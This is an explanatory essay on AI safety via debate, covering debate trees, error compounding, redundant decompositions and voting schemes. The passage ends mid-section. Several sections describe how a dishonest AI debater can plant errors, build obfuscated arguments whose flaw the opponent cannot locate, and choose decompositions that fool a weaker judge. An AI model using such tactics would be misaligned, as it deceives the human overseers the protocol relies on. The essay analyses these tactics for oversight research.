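# Redundant Decompositions and Consistency Checks in AI Debate Trees

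## What is a debate tree, and how does an error reach the top?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge who is weaker than either, typically a human with limited time. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*. They based it on the claim, which only experiments can settle, that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

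Irving and colleagues open with an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, and the judge leans towards him because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They follow this one line of dispute until they reach a statement that the judge can assess, without going through the beaches or the February weather. A debater who switches to a different argument midway loses. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where the best first move depends on the whole tree of possible games, but an amateur who watches a single game between two professionals learns something about which of them is stronger.

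### From a claim to a single leaf

Debaters break a complicated claim into parts. A *debate tree* consists of the claim under debate, the subclaims that a debater offers for it, the subclaims that support those, and so on down to the *leaves*, which are claims the judge can decide directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving a large change to a program's code. Bob says that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob disputes one step that calls a software library, Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge looks up the version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

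A town's accounts make a simpler example, with four departments, four quarters and 1 million spent in every cell.

| Spending (millions) | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Parks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Roads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Schools | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Town | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

A *decomposition* is a set of subclaims that should together settle a claim. Alice can split the total of 16 million by department, into subclaims such as "Roads spent 4 million", or by quarter, into subclaims such as "the town spent 4 million in Q3". Each set settles the total without the other, so the two are *redundant decompositions*. Both break down into the same sixteen cells.

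An *aggregation rule* turns the verdicts on the subclaims into a verdict on the claim above. For the accounts, the rule is that all four figures must be correct and must add up to the total. An argument under this rule is *conjunctive*, meaning it fails if any one of its subclaims is false. Its conclusion may still be true. If Alice puts Roads 1 million too high and Parks 1 million too low, her total is right even though her argument for it fails.

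Other rules are more forgiving. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use the example of a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers in a field support it. Their formal definition of an aggregation rule requires the right verdict only when every verdict below is right. It leaves open what happens when one of them is wrong, and this is where the rules come apart. "All must hold" flips on a single wrong verdict, and a comfortable majority does not. (The measure they use for this is called sensitivity, which is low when a false verdict requires many wrong subclaims.)

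Now suppose Alice claims a total of 17 million. Her department figures have to add up to 17 million, so she must overstate at least one of them, say Roads at 5 million. Bob challenges Roads. Alice has to spread 5 million over four quarters and puts 2 million in Q3. Bob challenges that cell, the judge opens the ledger and finds 1 million, and Alice loses. The judge has checked two additions and one cell out of sixteen. In a *single-path debate* like this one, the debaters follow one challenged subclaim at each level, and the leaf they reach decides the outcome.

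The number of judgments that debate avoids grows quickly with the size of the tree. If each claim has *q* subclaims and the tree is *d* levels deep, a judge who checked every leaf would have to make *q*<sup>*d*</sup> judgments. In a debate the judge checks only one leaf, which Irving and colleagues illustrate with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are in a range and how many of them lie in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. After twenty such halvings, a dispute about the first million or so numbers has narrowed to one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

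All of this depends on Bob choosing the right branch. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that winning a debate is evidence for the winner's answer only if the opponent played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. The 2018 theory guaranteed such an opponent by assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

### Accidental mistakes

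An accidental mistake can occur when Alice misreads a ledger entry or the judge misunderstands a leaf. In a conjunctive tree, nothing stops such a mistake from reaching the top. If the Q3 figure for Roads is wrong, the argument for the Roads total fails, so the argument for the town's total fails too.

Each added level multiplies the number of places where this can happen. If every claim has three subclaims, a tree with *d* levels has 3<sup>*d*</sup> leaves. If each leaf independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99<sup>3<sup>*d*</sup></sup>.

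| Levels | Leaves | Chance of at least one wrong leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 | 9% |
| 3 | 27 | 24% |
| 4 | 81 | 56% |
| 5 | 243 | 91% |

A five-level tree has 2.4 wrong leaves on average, even though each leaf is 99% reliable. Reducing the chance of at least one wrong leaf from 91% to 5% would require an error rate of about 1 in 4,700 per leaf.

Assuming that leaf errors are independent is a simplification. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, places the human judgments at the leaves and treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate. If errors cluster, the chance of at least one wrong leaf falls below 91% for the same average error rate. But clustered errors are easier to predict, so a dishonest debater can steer towards a leaf that the judge will probably get wrong.

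The effect of an accidental mistake on a single-path debate depends on whether anyone finds it. Suppose that Alice's conclusion is true but two of her 243 leaves contain mistakes. If Bob spots one, he can go straight to it and win despite being wrong, because under the rules of debate one flaw in the opponent's case is enough. If nobody can spot the mistakes, the debaters choose their path blindly. At an error rate of 1% per leaf, a blind path ends on a wrong leaf in one debate out of a hundred. In the other ninety-nine, the judge sees a sound leaf and accepts an argument that very probably contains an error elsewhere.

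### Planted errors

A *planted error* is a false subclaim that a dishonest debater adds to the tree to support a false conclusion. The claim of 17 million depended on one, and Bob found it easily because he knew the ledger. Experiments with human debaters showed that finding a planted error can be much harder.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports on work that a team at OpenAI did in the second half of 2019. People played the two debaters and the judge. The debaters understood physics, the judge did not, and one debater had to defend a wrong answer. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

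Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour, because the dishonest debater kept evading questions and diverting attention. The team therefore made the debates recursive. In each round, a debater supported a position with two to four claims in at most 250 characters, the opponent objected, and the next round addressed only one contested objection. To stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent.

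One difficulty remained after these repairs. Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which ties faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction such a difference would make a perpetual-motion machine possible. But in the honest role, Barnes could not say which step of the argument failed.

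In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described this as a general problem they had no fix for. An *obfuscated argument* is a large argument that both debaters know contains a flaw but neither can locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they had been studying. They published trees for three of these questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a subquestion with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers below a node are supposed to jointly imply the dishonest answer at that node. Nothing at the early branches indicates which half contains the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without reading every node.

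The honest trees were not much simpler. Two of them already had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree written out. The debaters barely disagreed at the leaves, where the widest gap was between near-certainty and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. So neither a long conjunctive argument nor a lack of obvious falsehoods at the leaves is a sign of dishonesty.

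These trees show that people can construct such arguments in ordinary language, but not how often the trick works. The team gave examples without success rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### An error that its author cannot find

Alice can plant an error without knowing where it is. Barnes and Christiano show how, using a construction in formal logic, where "X implies Y" (written X ⇒ Y) is false only if X is true and Y is false.

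Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks some statement A that, for all either debater knows, has a 50% chance of being true, and offers two subclaims:

- A
- A ⇒ F

Together, A and A ⇒ F would prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, because A ⇒ F is false when A is true and true when A is false. Bob knows that F is false, so he knows that one of the two is false, but he can only guess which.

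Alice then defends each subclaim in the same way. For A, she picks another even-odds statement B and offers B ⇒ A together with (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. For A ⇒ F, she picks C and offers C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) together with (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). The tree now has four leaves, and exactly one of them is false whatever the truth values of A, B and C.

| If the facts are | The only false leaf is |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B ⇒ A |
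| A false, B false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A true, C true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A true, C false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of one quarter. Another level gives eight leaves, again with one false, so the chance that a given leaf is the false one drops to one in eight. Each further level halves that chance. At ten levels it is 1 in 1,024, so Bob, who has to guess at every branch, almost always leads the judge to a true leaf.

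The same thing happens in an example with large numbers from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two huge primes. She divides the range below it into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but Bob would have to factor it to pick a bad interval, and no known method does that efficiently on an ordinary computer. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to succeed in a real debate, because Bob, the honest debater, could explain that finding factors is hard and that his failure to find one therefore proves little. They knew of no comparable way to expose the trick in the physics trees.

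If the judge believed Bob whenever he insisted that there was a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long and correct argument. Whether or not Bob is honest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says a flaw is unlikely and another who says it is likely. Spot checks hardly help, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is nearly every step of the dishonest one. Under the classic rules, an argument wins if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) accordingly describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that if exactly one answer is wrong and Bob doesn't know which, he has to check every step, which removes the advantage of recursion.

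More errors help Bob less than one might hope. Barnes and colleagues estimate that each blind choice between two halves puts about half of the remaining errors out of reach. If eight of 1,024 leaves are false, three blind choices leave one error within reach on average, and seven choices remain.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that, if debaters cannot be relied on to locate flaws, an argument deserves trust only when random search would expose its failure. It must be either small enough for a search to find a single flaw or "robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws". If one false leaf can make the argument fail, a judge picking leaves at random from even the 243-leaf tree has to read 231 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. If the argument can fail only when a tenth of its leaves are false, reading about 29 gives the same chance of finding a false one. Barnes and Christiano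 believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. Redundant decompositions are an attempt to add that robustness. The idea is that a total that has to come out right both by department and by quarter should be harder to falsify than one checked only one way.

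## How much does supporting a claim in several ways reduce error?

Alice can support the town's total by department and by quarter. Suppose she can also support it by supplier, and the judge reaches a separate verdict on each of the three decompositions. The benefit depends on how the judge combines the verdicts and on whether the decompositions fail for separate reasons. Assume for now that they do, which is the favourable case, since decompositions that share a false premise can fail together.

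### Three rules for three decompositions

A decomposition *survives* if the judge still accepts it after Bob attacks it. A decomposition of a true claim may fail to survive because the judge misreads a leaf, and a decomposition of a false claim may survive because Bob misses the flaw. For illustration, suppose each decomposition survives with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false.

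| Rule | Accepts a true claim | Accepts a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Only one decomposition offered | 90% | 20% |
| Any one of three suffices | 99.9% | 48.8% |
| A majority must survive | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| All three must survive | 72.9% | 0.8% |

Under the "any one suffices" rule, Alice gets three chances to convince the judge of a false claim. Each decomposition has a 20% chance of succeeding, so at least one succeeds nearly half the time. If false claims never survived, the judge should use this rule, because one sound proof establishes a claim no matter how many bad proofs accompany it.

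The three rules differ only in how many surviving decompositions they require:

| Decompositions that survive | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Two | 24.3% | 9.6% |
| One | 2.7% | 38.4% |
| None | 0.1% | 51.2% |

If the judge requires two survivors instead of three, she accepts another 24.3% of true claims and another 9.6% of false ones. If she requires one instead of two, she accepts only another 2.7% of true claims but another 38.4% of false ones. Each looser rule accepts more claims of both kinds, so changing the rule cannot reduce both false acceptance and false rejection.

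The rule that produces the fewest errors depends on what share of the claims are true. If half are true, the judge errs on 6.6% of claims under the majority rule, 14% under "all must survive" and 24% under "any one suffices". The majority rule has the lowest error rate when between 28% and 93% of claims are true. Above 93%, "any one suffices" has the lowest, because there are so few false claims to accept. These figures treat both kinds of error as equally bad. In oversight, accepting a false claim that some code is safe may well be much worse than rejecting a true one, which favours a stricter rule.

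*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives general versions of these results. If the judge requires a claim to pass every one of several independent checks, each pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the check's likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a true claim passes divided by the chance that a false one does. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so passing three checks turns even odds into 91 to 1. Majority voting helps only if each vote is right more than half the time. If Bob were so weak that false claims survived 60% of the time, a majority vote over three decompositions would accept 65% of them, which is worse than using one decomposition. Requiring all three to survive would still cut the figure to 22%.

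In Aksu's setting, the system generates another candidate answer when one fails a check. The claim in a debate is fixed, so a judge who wrongly rejects it has given the wrong verdict. She needs more decompositions to reduce both the rate at which she rejects true claims and the rate at which she accepts false ones. A majority vote over five decompositions accepts 99.1% of true claims and 5.8% of false ones.

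Majority voting also works best when the decompositions are about equally reliable. If one gives the wrong verdict 1% of the time and two others 15% of the time each, the majority is wrong 2.5% of the time, so the judge would do better to ignore the weaker two. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes this pattern in a system of three language-model agents. On one class of tasks the strongest agent rarely failed, and according to the paper's model of the system, most failures occurred because the two weaker agents outvoted it.

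### Errors over many levels

In the earlier example of a conjunctive tree, a 1% error rate at the leaves grew to 91% over five levels. Redundant decompositions can reverse this growth if the judge uses them at every node.

Let *e* be the probability that the verdict on a subclaim is wrong. As in that example, at least one of a decomposition's three verdicts is then wrong with probability

*p* = 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>3</sup>.

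Assume that any wrong verdict among the three spoils the whole decomposition. Each claim has three decompositions, and the majority is wrong if exactly two of them are spoiled, which has probability 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*), or if all three are, which has probability *p*<sup>3</sup>. The sum is the error rate one level up:

*g*(*p*) = 3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>.

With *e* at 1%, *p* is about 3% and *g*(*p*) is about 0.26%. Feeding 0.26% back in as the new *e* gives 0.018%.

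| Levels | One decomposition, leaves 1% wrong | Majority of three, leaves 1% wrong | Majority of three, leaves 4% wrong | Majority of three, leaves 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.26% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.018% | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 24% | 0.00009% | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 56% | under 0.00001% | 1.4% | 15% |
| 5 | 91% | under 0.00001% | 0.5% | 34% |

Errors shrink with every level if the leaf error rate *e* is below a threshold of about 4.4%, and grow if it is above. The threshold exists because the new error rate is roughly 27*e*<sup>2</sup> for small *e*, which is less than *e* only when *e* is small enough. The factor of 27 comes partly from the number of subclaims in each decomposition, since each extra subclaim adds a possible error. The threshold is about 10.8% with two subclaims per decomposition, 1.5% with five, and 0.35% with ten. So an argument that breaks each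 claim into ten parts needs leaves that are right more than 99.6% of the time before a majority of three reduces error.

The idea goes back to John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. According to *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018), the method works if the majority gates fail independently with probability at most 0.0073.

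All of this is a calculation, and it rests on several assumptions:

- **The judge evaluates the whole tree.** A single-path debate never collects the votes. Every claim now has nine subclaims under it instead of three, so the price in judgments climbs steeply with depth.
- **Errors are independent.** *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding of errors a useful null model rather than an established law. In the cases it reviews, runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly.
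- **Any wrong verdict spoils its decomposition.** This is fair for true claims and too harsh for false ones. Suppose Alice's claim is false because exactly one of her three subclaims is false. The decomposition then survives only if the judge errs on that subclaim and gets the other two right. With leaves 1% wrong, this happens 0.98% of the time rather than 3%, and a majority of three accepts the false claim about 0.03% of the time rather than 0.26%.
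- **Nothing goes wrong when the verdicts are combined.** That is realistic if a program counts yes and no votes. It is less so if a model has to write a summary for the level above. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, looked at 550 web searches by research agents that returned a single result, and the agent's next turn picked that result up only 57% of the time.
- **Alice can find three decompositions for every claim, all the way down.** Barnes and Christiano doubted that many important decisions have even one robust argument.

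*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) derives thresholds for a broader class of networks, in which agents hold subclaims and other agents check small groups of them. It considers only failures by silence, where an agent abstains, a check returns nothing or a message gets lost, and assumes that whatever does arrive is correct. Such failures are easier to repair because a single good check can fill a gap, whereas a wrong verdict has to be outvoted. The theory doesn't cover a judge who confidently gets a leaf wrong.

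### Voting at every node or once at the root

Taking a majority of the final verdicts from several complete trees, each with one decomposition per claim, is simpler but fails for deep trees. If a single five-level tree gives the wrong verdict on a true claim 91% of the time, a majority of three such trees is wrong 98% of the time.

The comparison stays lopsided even if both schemes get the same number of leaves. A tree that votes at every node over *d* levels has 9<sup>*d*</sup> leaves, which is enough for 3<sup>*d*</sup> complete trees with 3<sup>*d*</sup> leaves each.

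| Levels | Leaves judged | Wrong after one vote among complete trees | Wrong after voting at every node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 81 | 0.045% | 0.018% |
| 3 | 729 | 0.15% | 0.00009% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 85% | under 0.00001% |
| 5 | 59,049 | nearly 100% | under 0.00001% |

The two schemes have similar error rates for shallow trees. At four levels, a single tree is wrong more often than right (56%), so from that depth on, adding trees makes a wrong verdict more likely. Voting at the nodes avoids this because it corrects errors while they are still rare.

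Liu (2026) states in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that repeating a yes-or-no question favours whichever answer is already likelier. Repetition can therefore make wrong answers more likely on some questions even when average accuracy is good. In one of Liu's examples, 60% of the questions have an 80% chance of a right answer and the other 40% have a 30% chance. One vote is right 60% of the time on average, and five votes are right 63% of the time. With unlimited votes, accuracy falls back to 60%, because the majority is then right on only the easier 60% of questions.

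Real models show the same split. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, asked two small language models 198 graduate-level science questions and sampled at least 64 answers per question from each. Majority voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34% to 37% for one model and from 27% to 31% for the other. Yet it lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for the first model and 66% for the second; the averages rose because a few large gains outweighed many losses. These are weak models on hard questions, so the proportions will not carry over to stronger ones, but voting should still lower accuracy wherever a model's most likely answer is wrong.

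Letting the voters discuss their complete answers before voting may not help either. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reports an experiment with copies of one model in which the initial majority was wrong on 48 questions and right on 152. Discussion corrected 5 of the wrong majorities and overturned 6 of the right ones.

### A million steps without an error

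The closest experiment to voting at every node is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle rather than a debate. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure. When earlier tests asked models to write out the whole solution in one go, the models usually managed five or six disks and almost never more.

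Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model. Each call received the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For each step, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), on the theory that a long answer about a simple move probably reflects confused reasoning. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

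If a single answer is right with probability *p* and all wrong answers agree, the right one wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 moves, a run without voting would almost certainly fail within several thousand moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of finishing all million moves without a mistake, and requiring a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. The actual run had no mistakes.

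The run needed at least three answers per step, or more than 3.1 million in total, and these first three rounds accounted for nearly all of the cost. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost of a task with *s* steps grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, because the required lead rises only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each call handles *m* steps and the system votes on whole blocks, the cost also includes a factor of about 1/*p*<sup>*m*</sup>. This factor is negligible for blocks of ten steps, but at 1 error in 1,000 steps it has more than 450 digits if each call handles the whole solution.

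Voting at the root of a debate tree is like voting among complete solutions to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but the two fail for different reasons. Wrong Hanoi solutions rarely match each other, so the correct one would win once it appeared a few times, but getting it to appear that often takes too many samples. A debate ends in a yes or no verdict, so all the trees that go wrong on a true claim return the same "no" and together outvote the trees that get it right.

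The success also depended on errors being close to independent, which Meyerson and colleagues checked in two separate runs over 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step went wrong both times. In the full run, though, some steps were much harder than others for no apparent reason. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, as calls kept returning moves of disk 13 when the only legal move was of disk 2. Discarding malformed answers noticeably reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

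The puzzle is easier than a disputed argument in several ways. Every step has one correct answer, which follows from the current position, and a program can tell whether two answers match. The prompt included the strategy, so no model call had to work out how to divide up the task. In a debate, Alice can get the division into subclaims wrong. The votes in the experiment were repeated attempts at the *same* small step, which is like asking several judges about one leaf. That doesn't fix a decomposition whose subclaims fail to support the claim above them. Also, nobody was trying to make the system fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes another system with a vote at each step, explicitly treats model errors as accidents, so 2*f* + 1 agents can tolerate *f* faulty ones, whereas the classical result for malicious faults requires 3*f* + 1.

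### When some steps are wrong most of the time

A follow-up experiment shows that step-by-step voting breaks easily. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) compared the Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, where red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. With *n* pieces of each colour, the solution takes (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves, so 13 of each colour take 195 moves, far fewer than a million. OpenAI's o4-mini took one move at a time, and the system again accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead.

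| Pieces of each colour | Moves | Solved without voting | Solved with voting at each step | Solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

o4-mini almost never erred on most moves, but on a few it erred more than half the time, typically by leaving out one red piece when copying a long row of them. Voting then selects the mistake, and later calls don't correct it because each call is given only the current position. So in the recursion above, an *average* error rate below the threshold is no guarantee, because one leaf where the judge is usually wrong behaves quite differently from a hundred where she is occasionally wrong.

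The remedy in the last column is relevant to redundant decompositions because it reaches the same step by different routes. When the votes on a move disagree, LEAD has the model play out eight moves at a time, from both the current position and the one before it, and counts the answers each sequence gives for the disputed move. Without this pooling across starting points, success at 13 pieces fell from 76% to zero. Another model, GPT-5.2, got its hardest move right in half of its direct attempts, but in all of its attempts that began two moves earlier. So a second route can help where asking the same question again does not. However, the routes here are still closely related. LEAD also used almost five times as many tokens as plain voting at 13 pieces.

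Some steps are still much harder than others for newer models. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra do chains of 16 arithmetic steps on 16-digit numbers. The average error rate was 4.9% per step, but rates varied too sharply between steps for a single rate to describe the data.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that on some chains, where a mistake leaves no trace in later steps, no method that only samples and votes at the current step can avoid the logarithmic factor in the computation needed for the million-step run. A perfect checker that approves or rejects each answer removes this factor. In their arithmetic task, checking every four steps and redoing any segment that failed produced the right result in 99 of 100 chains, compared with 51 of 100 without checks. This took about as much computation as 25 steps instead of 16. A program did part of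 the checking, which made it more dependable than checks on most arguments can be. Still, the result suggests that an opponent who can find and point out the bad step may be more useful than extra votes.

### Nearest tests to a debate

No published experiment appears to have put redundant decompositions inside a debate and measured how often the judge errs. Li and colleagues analyse aggregation rules such as majority for debate, but their results are theorems.

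In an appendix, Meyerson and colleagues describe a system that has to find its own decompositions. Given a multiplication of two five-digit or six-digit numbers, some agents propose ways to split it into two simpler problems, others vote on which split to use, and the procedure repeats on each half. More agents then propose and vote on ways to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved all of the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones, well above the success rate of a single call. But it keeps only the winning split, so it never compares the products that different splits would give. The vote would catch a split that looks wrong to most agents, but not an error that only shows up when two splits give different products.

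*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) has several argument trees and an adversarial exchange. Five AI critics each look for limitations that a scientific paper fails to mention. An advocate for the paper's authors answers, and the critic must then revise the point or withdraw it. The trees stay separate until a final review, but they raise different criticisms rather than supporting one claim in several ways. They also go only one level deep, because deeper trees found few additional limitations and made the output substantially less precise. The system therefore cannot show whether errors shrink or grow from level to level.

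## When do separate decompositions fail together?

Redundant decompositions reduce errors from level to level only if they fail independently. Two decompositions are *independent* if the probability that one leads the judge to a wrong verdict is the same whether or not the other does. This must hold separately among true claims and among false ones. If each of two independent decompositions leads to a wrong verdict on 5% of claims, both do on only 0.25%.

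The definition concerns errors, not wording or layout. Splitting the town's accounts by department looks different from splitting them by quarter, but both splits add up the same sixteen cells, so a wrong number in one cell makes both totals wrong. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a software project with the same problem. Its programmers worked from specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all three, so "independence was syntactic only".

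### What decompositions can share

Independence can break down in at least four ways:

- Both decompositions rest on the same premise. The department and quarter totals come from one ledger, so if a clerk never entered an invoice for 1 million, both fall short by 1 million.
- The same model writes both. If it thinks that repaying a loan counts as spending, it will include the repayment under Roads in one table and under Q3 in the other.
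- The same judge reads both. Accountants put negative amounts in brackets, and a judge who doesn't know this will misread every table that contains a refund.
- A debater picks the decompositions that suit her. Alice knows that the suppliers' invoices would expose the missing million, so she offers the splits by department and by quarter and leaves out the suppliers.

Redundancy can fail even if the available decompositions are independent, because a debater can choose which ones to present. In the earlier example, each decomposition of a false claim had a 20% chance of surviving, and all three survived only 0.8% of the time. But suppose Alice can think of twenty decompositions and can tell in advance which ones will fool the judge. She will find at least three that will in 79% of cases.

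### The floor under the error rate

A *common-cause error* makes several decompositions fail together. Suppose each decomposition of a true claim errs 5% of the time, and a fifth of those errors come from a common cause that makes every decomposition fail. The common cause then affects 1% of claims. On the other 99%, each decomposition errs independently about 4% of the time.

| Decompositions in the vote | Majority wrong, all errors independent | Majority wrong, a fifth of the error shared |
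|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.0% |

Adding more decompositions cannot bring the rate below 1%. Stricter rules also have a floor. If false claims survive each decomposition 20% of the time, and a common cause accounts for a fifth of those survivals, then requiring a claim to survive all three decompositions accepts 4.4% of false claims, compared with 0.8% if the decompositions failed independently. Adding more decompositions cannot bring that figure below 4%.

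Decompositions can fail together even if a shared cause only partly explains their errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a minimum error rate for a group of voters whose errors depend partly on a hidden factor they all share. By its formula, if each voter is right 95% of the time and the hidden scores behind their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the group is still wrong on 1% of questions, however many voters it has.

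In a tree, the remaining 1% becomes the error rate of a subclaim one level up. A decomposition with ten such subclaims has about a 10% chance of containing a wrong one. If a fifth of that is again shared between decompositions, an error rate of about 2% remains however many are added. Without the shared part, unlimited decompositions would eliminate the error. With it, a leaf error rate of 1% grows to about 9% over four levels, even with unlimited decompositions for every claim. At the fifth level, each decomposition errs more than half the time, so adding more makes a wrong majority almost certain.

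With three subclaims per decomposition, the same 1% error rate falls to 0.08% over five levels. In this model, errors can shrink only if the shared fraction times the number of subclaims is below one, so when a fifth of the error is shared, a decomposition must have fewer than five subclaims. The model assumes that the shared errors at each node have a separate cause. If the whole tree relies on one false premise, voting at higher levels does not correct the error.

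### A case where good decompositions are guaranteed

In one special setting, independence requires no extra work. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises a method by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld for getting reliable answers from a faulty program. The simplest version works for functions where *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

Take the function that multiplies a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keeps the last two digits. A program for it is wrong on five of the hundred inputs, and one of them is 20. Asking for *f*(20) again just gives the same wrong answer. So the user draws a random number *r* and computes

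*f*(20 + *r*) − *f*(*r*),

keeping only the last two digits throughout. If *r* is 33, the program has to compute *f*(53) = 71 and *f*(33) = 31. The difference is 40, which is right, because 7 × 20 = 140.

Since *r* is equally likely to be any of the hundred numbers, so is 20 + *r*. Each of the two questions has a 5% chance of hitting a faulty input, so the chance that at least one does is at most 10%. This holds for every input, including those that the program always gets wrong when asked directly. Each try uses a fresh *r*, so the tries are independent, and at least five of nine fail about 0.09% of the time.

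Each try decomposes one claim into two subclaims. It works because each subclaim, taken alone, is a random question that carries no information about the original, so a hard question doesn't produce hard subquestions. It also works because *r* is picked at random after the program's faults are in place, so nobody can steer towards them. The final subtraction is valid for every *r*, so the user never has to judge whether the subclaims support the claim.

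Ordinary claims don't have this structure. Whether a bridge is safe depends on questions about that bridge, not on two questions drawn at random from all of engineering, and if its steel is unusual, many of the relevant questions are hard for the same reason. Sorting the sixteen cells of the town's accounts into random groups doesn't help much, because every grouping contains the same cells. Drawing at random from a list of decompositions doesn't help much either if Alice wrote the list.

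This property is special even in computer science. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If a conjecture that most complexity theorists accept is true, the hardest problems in NP have no random decomposition of this kind with all questions fixed in advance.

### Programs by separate authors

Without such a guarantee, people have tried to make failures independent by having authors work separately. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions fail independently.

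Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it, and then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests.

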